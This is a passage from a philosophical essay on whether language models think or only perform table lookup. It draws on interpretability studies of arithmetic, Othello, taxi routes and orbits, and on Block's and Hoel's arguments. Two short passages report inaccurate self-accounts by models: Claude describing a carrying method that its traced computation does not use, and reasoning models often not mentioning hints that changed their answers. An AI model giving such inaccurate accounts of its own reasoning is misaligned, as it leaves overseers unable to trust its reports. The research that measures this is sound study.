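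The experiments were narrow. Each used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, all with two characters and a fixed structure, although the researchers found similar mechanisms in two other models and in a second set of stories. When neither character can see the other, the model could also succeed by recording who did what, without representing beliefs, so the researchers added sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." They found another lookback that seems to give the model access to Carla's actions when it answers about Bob, but with only two characters they couldn't determine exactly what information it retrieves.

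### Representation, memorisation and understanding

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have internal representations. They consider several philosophical theories, which require a representation to carry information, affect behaviour, share the structure of what it represents, or have the right function. They think models meet the main conditions of each theory, partly because researchers can change what a model does by changing the relevant activations. But they leave open whether models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for beliefs and desires.

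The state for Texas is a representation that affects behaviour. It also combines with a separate state for "capital", whereas the stored letter pairs in Yetman's translation program don't combine with other states.

Yetman concludes that representations partly drive the behaviour of language models, and that memorisation and table lookup do not fully explain it. This partial role fits the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had both a direct path from Dallas to Austin and the path through Texas.

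Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding, which gives us a more detailed way to describe the results:

- Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which something appears. The features for "small" that work in English, French and Chinese are an example.
- Understanding of the state of the world connects concepts with facts and keeps track of changes. It includes connecting Dallas with Texas, and Carla's cup with coffee.
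- Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorised facts with a method that connects them.

They also stress that a model may use several mechanisms at once for one task, so its understanding may be very unlike ours. The experiments on Dallas, spiders and drinks give good evidence of the first two kinds, but they hardly test the third. A model can combine Texas with "capital" and still have to look up Austin, because there is no way to calculate the capital of Texas from the capitals of other states.

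## Are the inner steps a connected computation or a collection of shortcuts?

Addition is a better test of principled understanding than capitals are, because one method covers every sum. But a network could instead add correctly by using thousands of narrow learned rules. Each rule makes some answers a little more likely, and together they give the right answer the highest score. Researchers call each rule a heuristic and the collection a "bag of heuristics". *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that helps predict a model's answer without fully carrying out the correct rule.

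Three rules are enough to get 36 + 59 right:

- If the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, give a point to every answer that ends in 5.
- If the first number is in the thirties and the second in the fifties, give a point to every answer from 80 to 98.
- If the first number is from 35 to 39 and the second from 55 to 59, give a point to every answer from 90 to 98.

Only 95 gets all three points. We can call a machine that works this way a voting machine. It never carries a one, and each rule depends only on the question, not on the results of other rules.

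### Arithmetic by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic in much this way. They studied four models, including the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where later feed-forward blocks produce the answer. About 200 hidden units in each of these blocks, or 1.5%, account for most of the model's success. When the model reads "226 − 68 =", for example, one of the active units responds to any subtraction with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. The researchers matched 91% of the most important units to a rule of this kind.

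They then set all the units for one rule to zero. Accuracy on problems the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and generally fell less on other problems. The model still got many answers right, partly because other rules continued to support them.

This is good evidence that the units contribute as the rules predict, but it doesn't show what activates them. A unit that responds to results between 150 and 180 needs information about both numbers, so some rough subtraction must happen in that unit or before it. Nikankin and colleagues also found units that respond to only one of the numbers. These often seem to prepare information for later layers instead of directly promoting an answer, so even this account includes some states that feed into others.

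### A network that stops memorising

Small networks show that training can produce a general method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 is 2, because we subtract 12 from 14. The network had to do the same with 113 in place of 12.

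At first the model memorised its training examples and failed on pairs of numbers it hadn't seen. Much later, it suddenly began to get the new pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

As Millière and Buckner explain, the trained network treats each number as a rotation and combines the rotations. On a 12-hour clock, the method would go like this:

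1. Turn each number into an angle. Each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 6 becomes 180°. The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine.
2. Find the sine and cosine of the total angle, using the identities cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. The total is 420°, which is the same position as 60°.
3. Give each possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total. The score is highest when the two match, so the winner is 2.

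With 113 positions, neighbouring answers are only about 3° apart, so the answer next to the right one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network therefore uses several dials that turn at different speeds and adds up their scores. On a dial that turns 20 positions for each step, the neighbouring answer is about 64° away and scores only 0.44.

The total angle on a dial is a state that represents the sum, since "80, 50" and "70, 60" both lead to the same angle. The network resembles the adder in this respect. But although it is a textbook case of a general method, its dials don't affect one another, and it adds up their scores just as the voting machine does.

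The general circuit forms well before the jump. Nanda and colleagues tracked its growth by testing the network with only the dials' frequencies left in, and with only those removed. They distinguished three phases, memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup (*Clustering and Alignment*, 2024). The jump comes during cleanup. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorised answers hampers the general circuit until then.

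Training can favour the general circuit because it includes a penalty on large parameters, and the general circuit can give the same answers with smaller ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this explanation also correctly predicted the reverse change, in which a network loses its ability to generalise. The network gives the same answers to its training examples before and after grokking but processes them differently. This is a real but partial example of the contrast Block imagined, but new examples reveal the difference here, which they would not do in his case.

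A language model doesn't spend its whole training on one kind of sum, so it may not go through the same change. Nikankin and colleagues looked for an earlier mechanism in saved versions of Pythia, starting with the first that was good at arithmetic. They found only the same heuristics, which built up gradually.

### Do language models add by rotating?

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that language models do use a version of the clock method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers up to 99. Nikankin and colleagues had also studied GPT-J and Pythia.

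Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number by its position along a straight line and on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, the position of 36 on the circle that repeats every 10 shows that it ends in 6. They call the whole shape a helix. When they replaced a model's state for a number with only the position their helix assigned to it, the replacement had almost as much effect on the answer as the full state. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

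In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the total, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that would turn two helices into a third, so that step remains a conjecture. They also acknowledge that the models may use other methods as well.

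The two accounts may be compatible, with "heuristic" describing what single units do and "helix" describing what they do together. A unit that responds to even numbers could be reading the circle that repeats every 2, and a unit for answers that end in 5 could be reading the circle that repeats every 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated each of the most important 1% of GPT-J's units with waves that depend on the two numbers and their sum. When these approximations replaced the real units, the model performed about 75% as well.

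The helix for the total is a state that later layers use, but when the task is to add two numbers, the total is also the final answer. The helix is like the setting of the adder's wheels just before the machine prints the result. To find an intermediate step, we need a question whose answer isn't the sum.

### Parallel paths and a hidden 14

Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer. In it, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leads to a feature for a total near 92. The other path finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. Together, the estimate and the last digit single out 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one, which doesn't match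 the paths they had traced.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, but the model uses it for much more than sums. It is also active when the model predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The right year is 1995, which the model can reach by adding 36 to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so the same table entry helps cause answers in very different texts.

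Lindsey and colleagues also traced "(4 + 5) * 3". In their simplified copy of the model, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards the output "9". When the context shows there is more to calculate, the same features also feed into the features that lead to 27. This is the kind of running sum we looked for in the three adding machines.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of an intermediate sum. When Llama 3.1 8B is asked, for example, which month is six months after August, it treats August as 8 and adds 6 to get 14, a number in neither the question nor the answer. It then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and might have turned directly from August to February.

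They showed this by swapping states between different kinds of question:

- A state from "6 + 8 =", moved into a question about months, tended to make the model answer "February". Swaps of this kind worked about as often as the model normally gets the month right.
- A state from "six months after August", moved into an unrelated sum, tended to make the model answer "14". Over 60% of such swaps gave the expected total, or that total plus 100, and none gave a month.
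- Totals of 3 and 15 gave different numbers after a swap, although both stand for March.

Feucht and colleagues found the states with distributed alignment search, which can falsely identify steps that a network never takes. But they ran the search separately on sums and on months, and the states still worked when swapped between the two tasks. This would be very unlikely if the states were artifacts of the search.

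When the model got a question wrong, such as twenty months after October, a swap revealed the right total in 63% of cases, so it had often added correctly and then converted the total to the wrong month. In a follow-up, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), the same model was always right when the total was 12 or less, but was only 36.3% accurate across totals up to 96. Further training on the task sharpened the circles that the model already used for addition.

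The step from 6 and 8 to 14 mostly happens in one layer, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 units that fall into separate groups. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a less technical account by the company behind much of the research, explains that one group computes that the total is even, another that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and another that it ends in 4. No group depends on another's result. To control the answer through these circles, the researchers had to enlarge them to about ten times their natural size, so other parts of the network probably contribute as well. Still, the experiment shows how votes and steps can combine, with several small sums done in parallel producing 14, which then helps to produce February.

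### The Othello board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, such as "C3, C4, D5", without giving it the rules or a board. It learned to predict legal moves with very few mistakes, although there are far too many possible games to memorise.

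The researchers could read the state of each square from the network's activations and edit it there. After an edit, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even though the list of moves hadn't changed. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, got nearly perfect results with simple linear edits. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar board features in seven language models trained on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Nobody could edit a single square in a lookup tree for Othello, because the tree would only keep a pointer to the current place in it.

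In 2024, another team studied how the original network works out the board and found what looked like a bag of heuristics. One unit roughly follows the rule that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 count as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and other units then have to outweigh it. Later in the network, hundreds of units each respond to arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal.

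The network can't quite keep a board and update it after every move, as a person would, because it finishes computing the board only in its later layers, and the early layers can't use that result at the next move. A large set of rough rules may therefore be a sensible solution for a network of this design.

The team's best guess was that the network uses only independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out a more general method alongside them. But the heuristics are independent only within each stage. Those in the first stage together produce a representation of the board, and those in the second use it to predict moves. If someone edits that representation between the two stages, the predicted moves change to match.

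In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program built on a transformer. They found that in some positions it represents the best moves for later turns and that its choice of the present move depends on those representations, which local rules explain less easily.

### A taxi without a map?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, warn that legal moves alone are weak evidence that a program tracks the board. If Connect 4 had seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and players kept dropping discs until every column was full, a program that chose columns at random, with no record of the board, would make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

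They therefore devised tests that compare longer sequences, and applied them to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One test checks whether two routes to the same intersection allow the same continuations. It resembles our question of whether "4, 5" and "3, 6" lead to the same state, except that it uses only outputs. The models chose legal turns nearly 100% of the time but did badly on the new tests. The map the researchers reconstructed from the models' outputs contained streets in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The models also often went wrong when forced to take detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

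Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then looked inside one of these models, which had learned from random routes, and found a surprisingly accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time. They also changed the position state to put the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the model then chose the move that would be right from there, which it never did without the change.

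A separate state encodes the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the model still made legal moves but became much worse at reaching distant places. The two states together determine the next turn. The model also works out its position from its record of recent positions, without retracing all the earlier turns, so one position state feeds the next.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model fails because its states for thousands of intersections overlap. When a long ride is still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training, the signal for the right intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can outweigh it. They checked 146 pairs from the test with two routes, and both routes always led to a state for the correct intersection, even in the 94 pairs that had failed the test. Strengthening the position signal raised the success rate on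 detours from 63% to 72%, which supports the explanation, though many rides still failed.

Vafa and colleagues' verdict is better supported for the models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read fewer than a fifth of the intersections in those models, although both models could still track direction. The network's design also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers helped substantially on the taxi task, while widening them hardly helped.

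### Orbits without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked a similar question about physics. They trained a transformer on planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of information about the forces on the planets and tested how it extrapolated. If the model had relied on Newton's law of gravitation, the forces it predicted should have weakened with the square of the distance, but they followed a nonsensical formula instead.

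*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to how the model received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training the network treated neighbouring positions as unrelated. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. What the network learned then depended on how many earlier positions it was given. Probes found the measurements of an ellipse, the shape that Kepler discovered planets follow, when the network was given 100 positions, and the gravitational force when it was given only two. These probe results don't establish that the network uses either one.

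The network with the longer history made better predictions, but Liu and colleagues regard fitting curves as close to memorising the data, which seems too harsh. A few numbers are enough to describe an ellipse, and the same method works for orbits outside the network's training data. The method would fail in a system with two suns, where Newton's law would still apply. A network may therefore use a connected method without having learned Newton's law, though that method applies to fewer systems.

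### Does a collection of heuristics meet the criterion?

A pure voting machine would meet part of the criterion, because its votes are intermediate states that jointly produce the answer. A vote can also be a shared cause of the answers to a narrow group of sums, such as all those that add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Unlike the flat table, the machine could answer sums that nobody had stored.

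But no vote affects another, and unlike the two beliefs in the library example, the votes never combine into a further inner state. A pure voting machine therefore fails the version of the criterion that requires inner states to act on one another.

We can tell a vote from a step by changing it and checking whether this affects other computations or only the final scores. If we remove the rule for answers ending in 5, only the final scores change, and the other rules work as before. Changing Llama's 14 to 15 gives the later layers a different number to convert to a month, so the answer should change from February to March.

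None of the networks in these experiments seems to work by voting alone. Several use voting to carry out a single step, which produces a state that later parts of the network use. The Othello network's local rules produce a board, and Llama's separate groups of units produce a total. Finding heuristics in a network therefore doesn't show that it lacks connected steps. We also need to know whether the heuristics' results go straight to the output or into another state. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* reports a related limitation, that its results do not uniquely identify the mechanism behind a model's answers.

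A critic could reply that a chain of lookups is still only lookup, as in the machine that found each new running sum in a small table. Claude's feature for 6 and 9 is like an entry in that table. But if one such entry disqualified a system from thinking, it would also disqualify most people, who have memorized similar entries.

### Would human thought pass?

A test that allowed no stored answers or parallel shortcuts would exclude a great deal of human thinking. Most adults simply remember that 6 + 9 is 15. They may check a bill by its rough size and last digit. An experienced chess player often sees a good move without working through the alternatives.

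Functionalism requires less than that. The platitude about the library is that two beliefs tend to cause a third, and it doesn't specify how. For all ordinary people know, the change from two beliefs to three could be the sum of many small contributions from brain cells. The definition only requires that there are beliefs before and after the change and that the earlier ones cause the later one.

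A fairer strict test would be whether a thinker can fall back on a general method when shortcuts run out. Someone who remembers the sums of single digits can use them to add two numbers of any length on paper, carrying as she goes. The experiments give much less evidence of this ability. The modular addition network has a general circuit, but only for one task and 113 numbers. Llama 3.1 8B can add months correctly and then fail to name the right month.

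A single forward pass could not meet this test in full, because its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take in a row. But people can't add two 100-digit numbers at a glance either. They write down one digit at a time and use what they have written to find the next. A language model can do something similar by writing out its steps, so a fair comparison has to include many forward passes.

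## Do a model's earlier states shape its later ones during a conversation?

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson objected that Blockhead's past only selects the next node and never affects what the node contains. A conversation with a language model takes hundreds or thousands of forward passes, so to tell whether the same objection applies to the model, we need to know what one pass leaves behind for the next.

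### What carries over from token to token

A model writes a reply by adding one token to the text, then running again on the longer text. If it picks "fish" after "Thanks for all the", the next pass runs on all five words. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish the model's weights, which last, from its activations, which are temporary states of one computation. If all the activations disappeared after each pass, only the text would carry over.

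In practice, the program that runs the model saves the keys and values from every layer in a store called the key-value cache. When the model processes "fish", its attention heads use the keys and values already computed for the four earlier words. These can be reused because a token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so adding "fish" can't change the vectors at "the". For each new token, the program computes the vectors only at that token's position and adds its keys and values to the cache.

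The cache saves time but adds no information. If someone deleted it halfway through a conversation, the program could recompute the same keys and values, apart from tiny rounding differences, by running the text through the same weights. The model picks its tokens partly at random, but the text records which ones it picked. Some recent models also keep a fixed-size summary of the text, which the program could rebuild in the same way.

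An earlier state can affect a later one through the cache or through the chosen token. The cache holds a great deal of information, but in a standard transformer this information only moves from lower layers to higher ones. Each layer draws on what the layer below computed for earlier tokens, so a result from the last layer can't reach the first layer at the next token through the cache. The chosen token goes back into the first layer, but a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds at most about 16 bits, while a running vector has hundreds or thousands of numbers. So in a model with 96 layers, a chain of inner states can pass through at most 96 layers, however long the conversation, unless it goes through words the model has written.

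### Is the text the only memory?

The text and the weights determine everything in the cache, so the text might seem to be the model's only real memory. On this view, the model is like someone who forgets everything after each word and rereads the transcript before choosing the next.

This is right about what the program needs to store, but the saved states may still have an effect. The adder with the paper roll is similar. If someone disturbed its wheels after "4, 5", we could reset them to 9 by feeding in the digits from the roll again. But when a 3 arrives, the wheels produce the 12 without the roll.

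The rhyming experiment by Lindsey and colleagues shows the same thing in a language model. When they injected "green" at a line break, the model wrote a different next line, even though the text up to that point was unchanged. The later words changed because the model's attention heads drew on the altered state at the line break. Rebuilding the cache from the text then would have erased the injected plan.

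The case is harder for a model that runs without a cache. It recomputes the state at the line break for every new word, so the original state affects later words only through the token it helped to choose. But the model writes the same poem either way, and it would be odd if a setting that engineers use to save time determined whether it was thinking. Even without the cache, each pass contains a state at the line break that helps to cause the states at later words. In both cases, later states get their content from states like the earlier ones, which isn't true of Blockhead's nodes.

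### Fixed weights and stored nodes

A critic can still point out that the weights don't change during a conversation, and that they fix the probability of every token after every possible text. The conversation only determines which text the model is responding to, just as it only determines which of Blockhead's nodes is active. On this view, the model's dispositions at its thousandth token don't come from its dispositions at its first, because both are part of one function that was fixed before the conversation began.

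The natural reply is that the table selects a node that already exists, while the model computes activations that nobody stored. There are far more sensible texts than parameters, so the weights can't store a separate state for each one. We would have to do the computation to find out what state a new remark will produce. Developers also don't have to add anything to prepare a model for its thousandth exchange.

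Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson would probably not object to fixed instructions as such, since they think the Chinese room would understand Chinese if it controlled a robot. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, the man in the room keeps records that change as messages come in, and the rule book may include instructions for modifying the book itself, "even if only by leaving different pages open". Blockhead does roughly nothing more than leave different pages open, so presumably the man differs from it because he also does a lot of calculation. A model's weights are like the rules in his book, and its activations are like his changing records.

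But the reply doesn't rule out table lookup, because even a transformer that only looks up its answers computes new activations. In the network that reproduces the flat table, the hidden unit for "4, 5, 3" goes from 0 to 1. That 1 is new, but the answer it retrieves, 12, was already stored in the weights. To meet Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's demand, a later state has to get its content from earlier states, and only experiments can show whether it does. The planned rhyme and the link between Carla's cup and coffee are two cases where it does.

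A model's weights settle its response to every possible history in advance, apart from random choices of tokens, as the table's nodes do. But the cases of determinism and Pelczar's demon showed that this alone doesn't rule out thinking. So fixed weights don't make a model a lookup table, though it may still look up many of its answers.

### Written reasoning as a chain of causes

A result from a late layer can return to the early layers only through a token, so a model can take more steps if it writes them down. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. If a model writes "4 + 5 = 9" and then "9 + 3 = 12", the written 9 may have helped produce the 12, but the model may also have arrived at 12 before it wrote anything.

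Researchers test this by changing the model's written reasoning. They can cut it short and ask for an answer. They can insert a mistake, such as "4 + 5 = 8", and see whether the final answer changes to match. They can also resample a step, removing a sentence and having the model write a new one.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. On some tasks the answer depended heavily on the written steps, while on others the model mostly ignored them. Larger and more capable models relied less on their written reasoning on most of the tasks. This makes sense if a larger model can work out more within a single forward pass.

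*Thought Anchors* (2025) uses resampling to find which sentences in a model's reasoning most influence its answer. If the model reaches the right answer in 90% of continuations when it keeps a sentence, but in only 50% when it writes a different one in its place, the sentence has a large influence. If both figures are 90%, it probably has little. In two reasoning models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, the most influential sentences were those that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty. Sentences that did a calculation or recalled a fact had less influence.

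As with ablation, removing a calculation may have little effect just because the model has another way to get the result. If we remove "4 + 5 = 9", the model can easily redo the sum in the next sentence, so the answer may not change even though the model normally uses the 9. A plan is harder to replace because there are often several reasonable ways to continue.

The kinds of sentence that have the most influence also vary with the prompt. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) tested models on premises that contradict what they had learned in training. With the original prompt, the most influential sentences recalled facts or dealt with uncertainty, apparently because the models kept returning to what they knew about the real world. When the prompt told the models to begin by acknowledging that the premises were counterfactual, they gave more correct answers, and sentences that planned or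 calculated became the most influential.

Written reasoning can also leave out something that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. So we can't determine the causes of an answer from the reasoning alone. But the written steps may still have affected the answer, since the hint can influence it through the cache at the same time as they do.

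None of these tests would distinguish a complete lookup tree from a model that calculates. The tree would have entries for texts that contain mistakes, so changing "9" to "8" would move the pointer to a node where the answer is 11. A model's own words are part of its next input, so editing them changes that input. A real model is too small to have an entry for every mistake, so if it follows an unfamiliar mistake to the answer that mistake implies, that is good evidence that it is calculating. Researchers still have to change the model's activations to see how it reaches the answer.

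### Hoel's argument about consciousness

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel also compares fixed-weight models with lookup tables, but he draws a conclusion about consciousness, the capacity to have experiences. His 2026 essay *Don't dethrone consciousness!* recommends accepting that the models have intellectual abilities but rejecting the idea that they are conscious.

Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, starts from how scientists test a theory of consciousness. The theory predicts what a system experiences from facts about its insides. Scientists compare this prediction with what they infer from the system's behaviour, such as a report of seeing red. The argument then goes as follows:

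1. For any language model, there is a very wide network with one hidden layer that gives almost exactly the same outputs, and a lookup table that gives the same outputs as that network.
2. Our evidence that a language model is conscious comes from its outputs, so the evidence is the same for all three systems.
3. If a theory implies that the model is conscious and the table is not, its predictions differ where the evidence is the same. Hoel counts such a theory as falsified.
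4. If a theory implies that all three are conscious, it must rely on inputs and outputs alone. Its predictions could then never disagree with the evidence, so it can't be tested, and Hoel calls it trivial.
5. So no testable, non-trivial theory implies that language models are conscious. If some theory of this kind is true, they are not conscious.

Hoel thinks this argument doesn't apply to people because they learn all the time. He calls a system static if the same input always produces the same output, leaving aside randomness and any changes that inputs didn't cause. A static table can't replace a person, because a person's responses change with experience. Language models do adapt to what someone tells them in a conversation, but Hoel attributes this to external memory. The model receives each new message with the whole conversation so far, and the same message and history always give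 the same probabilities.

Hoel says that continual learning may be necessary for consciousness without being sufficient, and that his argument does not rule out consciousness during training. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), he also concedes that adding a minimal form of learning to a deployed model would invalidate the disproof. He now proposes making AI systems more like lookup tables, for example by replacing some calculations with stored results, so that fewer theories of consciousness could apply to them.

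### Replies to Hoel

One reply is that the lookup table would be too big to build. The blog post *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* calculates that a table equivalent to Pythia-12B, a model of about 40 gigabytes, would need about 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes. The post argues that because nobody could watch such a table behave, there is no evidence about it to compare with the evidence about the model. Hoel answers in a comment that a machine that would refute general relativity would still count against the theory even if it were too big to build. This is much like Block's defence of his own table, and it works for the same reason. But it also weakens one of Hoel's reasons for treating people differently, which is that a table equivalent to a human brain might be impossible to build.

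Another critique, *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, accepts that Hoel's conclusion follows from his premises, but rejects the premise that a system can be conscious only if a testable, non-trivial theory implies that it is. The post argues that, by Hoel's standard, we have no such theory of which systems compute, yet we don't conclude that language models don't compute. This seems to be the most serious problem with the last step of Hoel's argument. His argument may show that science can't establish consciousness in a language model by comparing reports with predictions, but the model could still be conscious.

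An earlier post by the same blogger, *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, points out that the argument also assumes that two philosophical views are false. The first is that consciousness is whatever plays a certain causal role, such as producing reports of experience. The second is that a non-physical mind affects the physical world. Hoel replies that both views are extreme and would themselves imply that language models aren't conscious. But the first view doesn't clearly imply this, since a language model might have a state that plays the right role.

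Hoel's distinction between learning and external memory is also hard to maintain. Someone who types "What did I just say?" twice in a conversation should get two different answers. Hoel can call the model static only by treating the whole conversation as the input each time. But we could also treat the whole conversation as the input to a machine that changes its weights after every remark. If we restarted it with its original weights and gave it the same remarks, it would give the same answers, apart from any randomness. Hoel therefore needs a reason to count a history stored in weights as part of the system but one stored in the cache as outside it.

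Jones's Blockhead twin complicates this. It takes in one input at a time and tracks them with an internal pointer, so it can answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday. It isn't static by Hoel's definition. If moving the pointer counts as learning, adding to a cache should count too. If it doesn't, a machine that never learns could behave exactly like Jones for his whole life, and Hoel's argument would apply to Jones as well. Hoel speculates that human learning might not involve reading and writing any separate memory, which could rule out such substitutes.

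The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) draw a more modest conclusion from a similar difference. In a commentary on Anthropic's study of unspoken words, they give several reasons for caution in comparing models with human minds, including that models lack a lasting memory of particular events (episodic memory) and a body. They don't treat any of these differences as a disproof.

Hoel's argument would work even less well if we replaced "conscious" with "thinking". Distinguishing between two systems with the same behaviour would then count against a theory, but under psychologism we should make that distinction. Our evidence about thinking also isn't limited to outputs. Researchers can replace a language model's internal representation of "spider" with one of "ant", but a flat table that stores only the finished answer has no such representation to replace.

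## Is it unfair to other kinds of mind to demand a certain inner structure?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it estimates the total along one path and finds the last digit along another, which is not how schools teach addition. If thinking depends on what happens inside a system, someone might conclude from this difference that the model doesn't think. The same reasoning could lead us to deny that an intelligent alien thinks. Philosophers call it chauvinism when we wrongly deny that something has a mind because its insides differ from ours.

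### Block's Martians

Block discusses this charge at the start of his 1981 paper. Suppose we meet Martians who behave just as we do. We learn each other's languages, they write for our journals, and we enjoy each other's films. Then psychologists from the two planets compare notes and find that the underlying mechanisms are very different.

Block compares the differences to choices in engineering. A designer who wants a machine to draw conclusions from English sentences could store the sentences in English and write rules of inference for English. Or she could have the machine translate each sentence into an artificial language that makes its logical form plain, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that Martians weren't intelligent because they had one design and we had the other.

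The philosopher Michael Dummett held that if a Martian or a robot used a human language as we do, we would be as justified in crediting it with knowledge of the language as we are with a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Block agrees that there is probably no single kind of processing behind all intelligent behaviour. But psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligent behaviour, and Block's example is table lookup.

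Block then imagines a critic who still suspects chauvinism. The critic says that a system that works very differently from us may lack what we call "intelligence", but we equally lack what it would call "shmintelligence", and asks why intelligence should be considered any better. Block replies that his machine lacks intelligence because its processing lacks the necessary richness, not merely because it differs from us.

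Block can't say what richness is, so the critic could ask how he knows that the Martians have it. He could answer with the interaction criterion, since stored sentences combine to produce new ones in both designs for drawing conclusions but not in the table.

Another imagined critic asks what Block would say if people turned out to work like his table-lookup machine. Block isn't sure. If "intelligence" means whatever processing people have, he would have to admit that the machine is intelligent. But he suggests in a footnote that the word's meaning also includes a minimal description, which table lookup doesn't meet. This answer seems fairer because it holds people to the same standard as everything else.

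### Too strict or too loose

Three years earlier, Block had argued in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists make at least one of two mistakes they accuse others of making. They accuse behaviourists of what Block calls liberalism, which is attributing minds to things that don't have them. They accuse those who identify pain with a brain state of chauvinism, which is denying minds to things that do have them, in this case creatures without brains.

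Block's main example of liberalism is a human-looking body with a group of little men in its head. A card on the wall shows the system's current state, and a bank of lights shows the input. When the card shows "G" and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to "M". Each man handles a single combination of state and input, and together they make the body behave as you would. In a second version, a billion people in China do the same work by radio for an hour, and satellites display the current state. Block doubts that either system has any mental states, and especially that it has conscious experience.

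A functionalist could exclude such systems by using scientific psychology instead of common knowledge to define the causal roles of mental states, a view Block calls psychofunctionalism. He accepts that if every psychological theory true of us were also true of a system of little men, we would have good reason to think it had beliefs and memories, but he still doubts that it would have experiences.

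But this stricter requirement excludes the Martians, since human psychology isn't true of them. In this version, they may have learned what we are born with, or their brains may use a lot of memory to reduce calculation. A psychology that covered all creatures with minds would avoid the problem, but we would have to decide which creatures to include. Block accepts that scientists might settle this gradually, as they have in other fields, and that the dilemma would then disappear. He thinks nobody can yet tell whether they will.

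Inputs and outputs raise the same difficulty. Describing them as nerve impulses excludes machines, and describing outputs as movements of arms and legs excludes any snake-like creatures that can think. But if we require only that there be some inputs and outputs, almost anything could qualify as having a mind. For example, a wealthy sheikh might manipulate Bolivia's economy until its financial states were related in the same way as his own mental states. Block takes for granted that the economy wouldn't have a mind. He thinks functionalists need to provide a description that avoids both mistakes, though he doesn't claim to have refuted functionalism.

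### How strict is a demand for interaction?

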